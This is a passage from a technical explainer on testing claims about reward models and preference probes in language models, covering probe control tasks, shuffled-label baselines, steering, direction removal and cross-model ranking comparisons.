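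The experiments ruled out some explanations for the losses. Averaging the hidden states of all the response's tokens in the explicit model didn't remove the gap, and neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit one. The gap also isn't explained by implicit models having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On the Hamiltonian-cycle task, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but couldn't produce a single valid cycle.

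In that task, two models learned the same rule from the same pairs, but only the explicit one has a single reward direction at its output. Whether a model has that direction therefore depends on how developers read out the reward, and their choice also affects which new responses the model ranks correctly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, an implicit model based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.4 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7, but the two models had different training data.

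### Predicting which tasks a model will choose

Gilg and colleagues study language models' own choices with a probe placed further from the output. When a model has to start its answer with "Task A" or "Task B", the last layer has a built-in direction for the letter. Their probe avoids that position by reading a prompt that contains only one task. In Gemma-3-27B, it reads layer 32 of 62 at the marker that ends the user's turn. The model isn't choosing between anything at that point, and the output matrix doesn't read that layer directly.

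The labels come from separate prompts in which the model sees two tasks and completes one. The 6,000 tasks include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers fit a number μ, called a utility, for each task. The rule resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses the normal distribution:

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so a lead of 1 gives an 84% chance of choosing A. A linear probe is then fit to predict μ from the hidden state.

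An earlier forum post on this project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gave its main results for Gemma-3-27B. Its author also trained the same kind of probe on GPT-OSS-120B, and its correlation on unseen tasks reached 0.915. The later paper repeated the work with a different set of tasks and added the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. For the last column, the researchers trained the probe with one topic left out at a time and tested it on that topic.

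| Model and source | Correlation on unseen tasks | Correlation on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, forum post | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The probe trains on 4,000 tasks and Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 numbers, so only results on unseen tasks count as evidence. Gemma's architecture doesn't guarantee any of the correlations in the table, whereas a reward model's architecture does guarantee that a probe can recover the model's score from its final hidden state.

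A high correlation could come from recognising the kind of task. If Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks, a probe that detects mathematics will predict some of its choices. The forum post compared the probe with one fitted to a small text-embedding model, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics. After a reader objected that this baseline was too weak, a probe fitted to a much larger embedding model came close to the 0.63 reached by the probe on pretrained Gemma, before instruction tuning. A good description of the task therefore predicts a substantial part of the model's choices, though in the later paper the probes on both language models still beat the one on the larger embedding model.

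### Changing the preferences

A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was about 0.95 for tasks about the named subject, and still 0.86 when cheese appeared in an unrelated task, such as a mathematics problem. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, from an interest in some subject to a dislike of it. The probe identified the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

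A probe that detected only cheese would give similar scores whether the prompt praised cheese or disparaged it. But a probe that detected favorable descriptions of a subject in the context could pass these tests without measuring anything that drives the model's choices.

The results for personas (characters the model is prompted to play) are less clear. An "evil" persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. Predictions from the probe trained on the default assistant correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, so the probe wasn't simply reproducing the assistant's preferences. But this correlation is weak, and the forum post reported −0.16 for a persona with the same name and a very similar description, so the sign seems to depend on details of the experiment.

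The probe also gave harmful exchanges lower scores than harmless ones under the default assistant and higher scores under the evil persona. This reversal appeared only in Gemma and only after a response. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap shrank without changing sign. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic instead of prompting it, the default probe's correlation with the fine-tuned model's utilities was −0.10. Gilg and colleagues call the preference representation "largely shared across personas" in their ICML 2026 abstract, but in the revised paper they claim only that some preference information transfers.

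The probes for different personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, though each predicted the other personas' choices to some extent. As with ArmoRM's heads, nearly perpendicular vectors can still give correlated outputs.

### Steering and removing the preference vector

The two accounts differ most on steering. Gilg and colleagues gained almost complete control over Gemma's choices by steering at layer 23, within the range of layers where steering worked. In the forum post, the same kind of intervention with a vector from layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference.

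The vector also changed the choices of Gemma's personas. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which is evidence that it does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Steering barely worked on Qwen. Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, but steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs, and they suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, may weaken this kind of intervention. The result still shows that a vector can predict choices very well but have little effect on them, which is impossible for w at the input to a reward head.

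If we remove w from a reward model's final hidden states, every response gets the same score, b. By contrast, when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's hidden states, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Either the model has other ways to make the choice, or removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. The second explanation fits poorly with the control, in which removing a random direction changed 4% to 25% of choices. That is surprisingly many, because a random direction holds on average only 1/5,376 of a hidden state's squared length.

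Other directions also predict the utilities. After removing the first probe's direction, the researchers trained a new probe that did almost as well on unseen tasks, but its accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply. They therefore claim that a preference vector exists, not that it is the only one.

### What else the vector could represent

The interpretation of these results depends on where in the prompt the hidden states come from. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's hidden states from the end of a two-task prompt into the same prompt with the tasks in reverse order. This flipped the choice in about 84% of cases. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the choice still flipped in about 31% of cases. Part of what the model stores at the end of the prompt therefore seems to mean "the task in this position". A probe trained on those hidden states could predict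 choices partly from position, which is not possible for a probe trained on single-task prompts.

A reader of the forum post suggested that the probe might detect which text is likely to feature in the model's answer, with no evaluation involved. The reply was that the probe's input is a single task, with no alternative to compare it with. The probe could still be detecting some other property of a single task, such as how likely the model is to comply with it. The same vector separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. It may represent something broader than task preference, such as approval, or a mixture of properties that usually occur together.

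Even if the vector represents preference, it concerns the model's choices between tasks, while a reward model estimates which of two responses to the same prompt people would prefer. A model could choose writing fiction over summarising reports and still write summaries that people like better than its stories. To test whether the two kinds of preference are related, researchers could apply the probe to pairs of responses with human labels and check how often it scores the preferred response higher. This would need no new method, because the probe already gives usable scores at the end of a response.

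## Tests that separate a finding from the built-in readout

A linear head produces some results no matter what the model has learned. To check whether a finding is one of these, researchers can repeat the analysis where there is no preference to find, such as with random labels or an untrained network, and see whether the result changes.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can be accurate because the hidden states contain the property it predicts, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their main example was a probe that predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. **Selectivity**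 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For two probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, it came to

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

probe with a hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have learned nearly any tagging, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

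The same subtraction shows when a probe has only recovered the built-in readout. Suppose a linear probe recovers a reward model's score from the final hidden state h with a correlation of 1. A control probe fit to predict q·h, where q is a random vector, also has a correlation of 1, so the selectivity (the difference between the two) is 0. Selectivity is informative only for labels from outside the model, such as human ratings of politeness.

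A probe can beat chance on random control labels only if the labelled items appear in both training and test. Whole responses rarely recur as words do, so a control for a politeness probe could give each prompt a random label and test the probe on new responses to the same prompts. High control accuracy would mean that the probe can recognise prompts, which may also be how it predicts politeness.

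Hewitt and Liang meant control accuracy to measure the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values:

| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, control tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
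| With a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |

Control accuracy fell by 13 and 24 points from one network to the other, so it does not depend only on the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the hidden states identify individual words well, rather than that the probe is too flexible. With the reset network as a second baseline, GPT-2's training accounts for 51 points of the linear probe's accuracy on real tags. Barez and colleagues recommend both reporting control tasks and comparing with probes on random representations.

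Random labels can also provide a significance test if the researcher refits the probe after every shuffle. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. In simulations with no real effect, refitting gave false positives 2% of the time, while resampling the examples with a fixed probe gave them up to 9% of the time. Braun also trained a classifier on only the surface features of the text. If word count and formatting predict "helpful" as well as a probe does, the probe may be detecting only those features.

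### Shuffled labels and random directions

Researchers can use random labels to test a whole reward model, not just a probe. They retrain the model with the same settings, but with each preference label chosen by coin toss, and repeat the analysis. Anything the linear head guarantees will also appear in the new model, so only results that differ between the two models can be evidence of learned preference.

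Models trained on shuffled labels should rank about half of unseen pairs correctly, and overall they do. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on entirely random labels. But the model's accuracy in the four RewardBench categories ranged from 44.1% to 66.8%, probably because pairs within a category tend to differ in similar ways. An accuracy of 65% in one category should therefore be compared with the accuracies of several shuffled-label models, not with 50%.

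A reward model trained on random labels can still produce scores that correlate with features of the response. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 hh-rlhf pairs after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. At 50%, the labels are equivalent to coin tosses, yet the scores of a small DeBERTa model had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Wu interprets this as growing reliance on surface features. However, coin-toss labels favour the longer response only half the time, so they don't consistently train the model to reward length. Length may instead account for much of the variation in the hidden states, so that many directions correlate with it by chance. In that case, the sign of the correlation should vary between training runs.

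Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The coin-toss model's top score rose steadily with the number of candidates. It couldn't have fallen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the same picks no higher than random ones.

A baseline model needs all of its labels shuffled, because a partly shuffled model still contains a lot of preference information. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, the DeBERTa model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, although swapping about 16% was enough to halve its average score gap.

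Replacing w with random vectors takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The backbone stays the same, so this tests whether a result depends on w in particular. A ranking of layers by attribution would be informative if it differed between w and nearly all of, say, 1,000 random vectors.

Ordinary random vectors can be too easy to beat, because hidden states may hardly vary along them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore adds random directions along which the hidden states vary as much as along the tested direction, to within 20%. Random vectors can also be too hard to beat if reward training has narrowed the features, because many of them then rank responses much as w does. This may be why random heads did so well against Decomposed Reward Models. A tie between w and random vectors could mean that the backbone has learned nothing about preference, or that it has spread what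 it learned across most directions. Shuffled-label training can distinguish these cases.

A baseline is also an estimate with its own error. In one of Braun's tests, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after accounting for variation in the baseline correction across random splits of the data. For reward models, this means training several shuffled-label models with different random seeds and reporting how much they vary.

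### The same analysis before reward training

Training on shuffled labels shows what training does when there is no preference to learn. To test what the backbone already encoded before reward training, the researcher runs the backbone from before and after that training on the same responses, fits a new linear head to each version's frozen hidden states, and compares the heads on unseen pairs.

Applying the final w to hidden states from earlier checkpoints would be a mistake. Barez and colleagues explain that checkpoints of the same model may represent information in different bases, so a probe fitted to one checkpoint does worse on another. Training can also rotate the direction that represents a feature, which makes an old feature look new. Fitting a separate head to each checkpoint avoids this problem.

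The comparison works best when it includes a model trained on shuffled labels. Suppose the effective rank of the hidden states falls from 120 to 50 after training on human labels, and from 120 to 55 after training on shuffled ones. Nearly all of the drop comes from the training method. Now suppose a new linear head gets 62% of unseen pairs right before reward training, 74% after training on human labels and 62% after training on shuffled ones. The extra 12 points must come from the human labels. If the head had already reached 74% before reward training, the training would have added nothing that a linear head can use.

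Comparing copies of a reward model saved during training can also reveal preferences it inherited. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings, saving a copy of each every 1,000 steps. They scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma model ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

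The gap between the two reward models was widest in the first saved copies, narrowed over the first four, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, without closing. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, so part of what the reward models favoured came from before reward training. With another dataset, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The linear head can't explain the gap, because both models have one.

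### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

To test whether a direction matters, researchers often remove it from the hidden states and see what stops working. Removing a probe's or reward head's own direction always makes it fail, even if the hidden states still contain the same information along other directions. Researchers can check for this by fitting a new probe to what remains.

In the three-dimensional example, the difference vector between the clear answer A and the rambling answer B is (0.5, −0.5, 0). Removing its component along w = (2, −1, 2) leaves (0.17, −0.33, −0.33), and the old head now scores the two answers equally. But a new head, (1, −2, −2), gives A a lead of 1.5, the same as before. With only one pair, some head can nearly always score A above B, so a fair test has to use pairs that the new head wasn't fitted to.

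Jiang ran this check on 60 small networks, covering five architectures, three tasks and four random seeds. The networks had to track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity) or how many brackets were open. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a refitted probe came within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. In one transformer, the bracket probe was 100% accurate before and after the removal.

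Removing the direction reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by less than 5% on the other two tasks. The refitted probes could still read both the bracket count and the parity information, so these results don't show that the networks need the bracket count or that they make no use of the parity information.

A stronger test repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance, then runs the network with all of those directions removed. As a control, Jiang removes a random subspace of the same dimension. On parity and a task of reordering three objects, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on information that had seemed irrelevant when Jiang removed only one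 direction.

The random comparison is essential for the bracket task because the procedure reached its limit there, removing 100 of 128 directions, and removing 100 random dimensions caused a drop of 31% to 64% by itself. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a network could still use that information non-linearly.

A researcher can test whether preference information lies along a single direction in a reward model's final hidden state by counting how many directions they have to remove before a refitted head drops to 50% accuracy on unseen human comparisons. If removing one is enough, the linearly readable preference information lies along that direction. Fein and colleagues found something close to this for hedging, where a second classifier could detect almost nothing. If it takes 30, the original head was using one of many usable directions. This test shows only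 where the information is, because the model's own score depends on w alone. To test whether the model uses some information to compute its score, a researcher should remove it at an earlier layer and let the later layers run.

### Adding heads and testing them on new people

A single head can't show how many dimensions preference has, but the number becomes measurable if people share k heads and weight them differently. Person i's reward is then

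rᵢ = λᵢ₁r₁ + λᵢ₂r₂ + … + λᵢₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the heads' scores and the λs are that person's weights. With k = 1, any two people must rank all responses in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, unless one of them has a weight of zero. With k = 2, one person can care mostly about correctness and another mostly about brevity.

The test is to train models with different values of k and plot how well each predicts the choices of people who weren't in the training data. *LoRe* (2025) sets out a suitable design, in which choices from one group of people train the shared heads. Each person in a second group then supplies a few choices, which set that person's weights, and the model predicts the rest of their choices. A researcher can do the same with attributes, for instance by training heads on ratings of some attributes and testing whether a mixture of those heads predicts one left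 out of training.

A discovery would be a clear rise in accuracy on new people as the number of heads, k, increases, followed by a plateau. Accuracy on the training choices can't show this, because the best possible fit never gets worse as k increases. As a control, the researcher could randomly reassign the choices to people. Any gain from extra heads that remains after this reassignment can't come from differences between people.

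*One Adapts to Any* makes this kind of comparison on PRISM, a set of conversations in which 1,287 people gave feedback, and on summaries of Reddit posts compared by 40 people. Accuracy rose slightly when the method used two shared reward functions instead of one, then stayed flat with more. For people outside the training group, the version with two functions reached 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on the summaries, compared with 64.2% and 67.8% for a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone.

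The plateau could mean that people differ mainly along one or two dimensions, but it could also come from the data or the features. PRISM has about six conversations per person, and the researchers used half of them for testing. The remaining three or so may be too few to set more than two weights. The features came from a Skywork reward model, whose earlier training with a single output may have removed differences that matter to only some people. Repeating the test with more choices per person, and with features from an ordinary language model, would show whether the plateau moves.

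Even a clear plateau would not identify the dimensions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) that any invertible matrix can mix the heads without changing anyone's reward, as long as its inverse adjusts everyone's weights. Suppose one head scores correctness, c, and another brevity, s. A person with weights 3 and 1 has the reward 3c + s. Heads for c + s and c − s, with weights 2 and 1, give the same reward. The data can support the claim that two heads work better than one, but can't show that one of them is "correctness" without labels from another source.

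### Comparing models by their rankings

If two reward models have learned the same preferences, they should rank responses similarly. Rankings can be compared even though the models' raw scores are on different scales. The weight vectors can't show whether the preferences match, because hidden states in different models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

Kendall's τ is a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D agree on five of six pairs, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

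Zero is too low a baseline for agreement between models, because models can agree for reasons unrelated to preference. Wu's DeBERTa model trained on coin-toss labels still ranked 56% of test pairs in the same order as the one trained on the original labels. A fair comparison therefore includes models trained on shuffled labels as a lower reference and repeated training runs of the same model as an upper one.

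*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten leading reward models, including ArmoRM. It scores every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma models) as a complete answer to the "greatest thing ever" question. This ranks the whole vocabulary without sampling answers.

All the models' rankings correlated positively, but they differed considerably, even between models trained for similar purposes. For example, of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training against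 harmful text.

They then looked for what made models agree. The best regression explained 80% of the variation in the correlations, using closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard and whether two models shared a base model. Leaderboard closeness had by far the larger coefficient, 0.69 against 0.05. That difference may be misleading if the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself. Only a model paired with itself has no gap in leaderboard position, so the closeness measure would identify exactly those cases.

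The 2026 experiment is stronger evidence for the influence of the base model because it changed the base model and kept the training data and settings the same. Both studies rely mainly on one-word answers, while reward models usually score long responses. Repeating the comparison on ordinary responses to the same prompts would show whether the differences matter in normal use.

### Common claims and their null results

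| Claim | What could happen without it being true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents human preference as a direction | Every linear head has a reward direction, even with random weights | Compare accuracy on unseen pairs with that of shuffled-label models |
| A probe can read the reward from the final hidden state | A linear probe can recover any linear function of that state | Use a control task and labels from outside the model |
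| Steering along a concept changes the reward linearly | Steering at the head's input is linear for any vector | Steer at an earlier layer and compare with random directions |
| Certain layers produce the reward | Attributions add up for any vector, and large updates tend to rank high | Replace w with random directions, then confirm by patching |
| Preference is low-dimensional because the features are | Training can narrow features towards the number of outputs | Compare with the backbone before reward training and with a shuffled-label model |
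| Preference information lies along one direction | Removing w always makes every score equal | Refit a head and test it on unseen pairs |
| People's preferences vary along k dimensions | A model with k heads has at most k reward dimensions | Vary k and test on new people |
| Each head represents a separate quality | Mixtures of the heads can make identical predictions | Test each head on outside labels, using responses that differ in one quality |
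| Two models have learned the same preferences | Both may track something simple, such as length | Compare rankings, with shuffled-label models and repeated runs as references |
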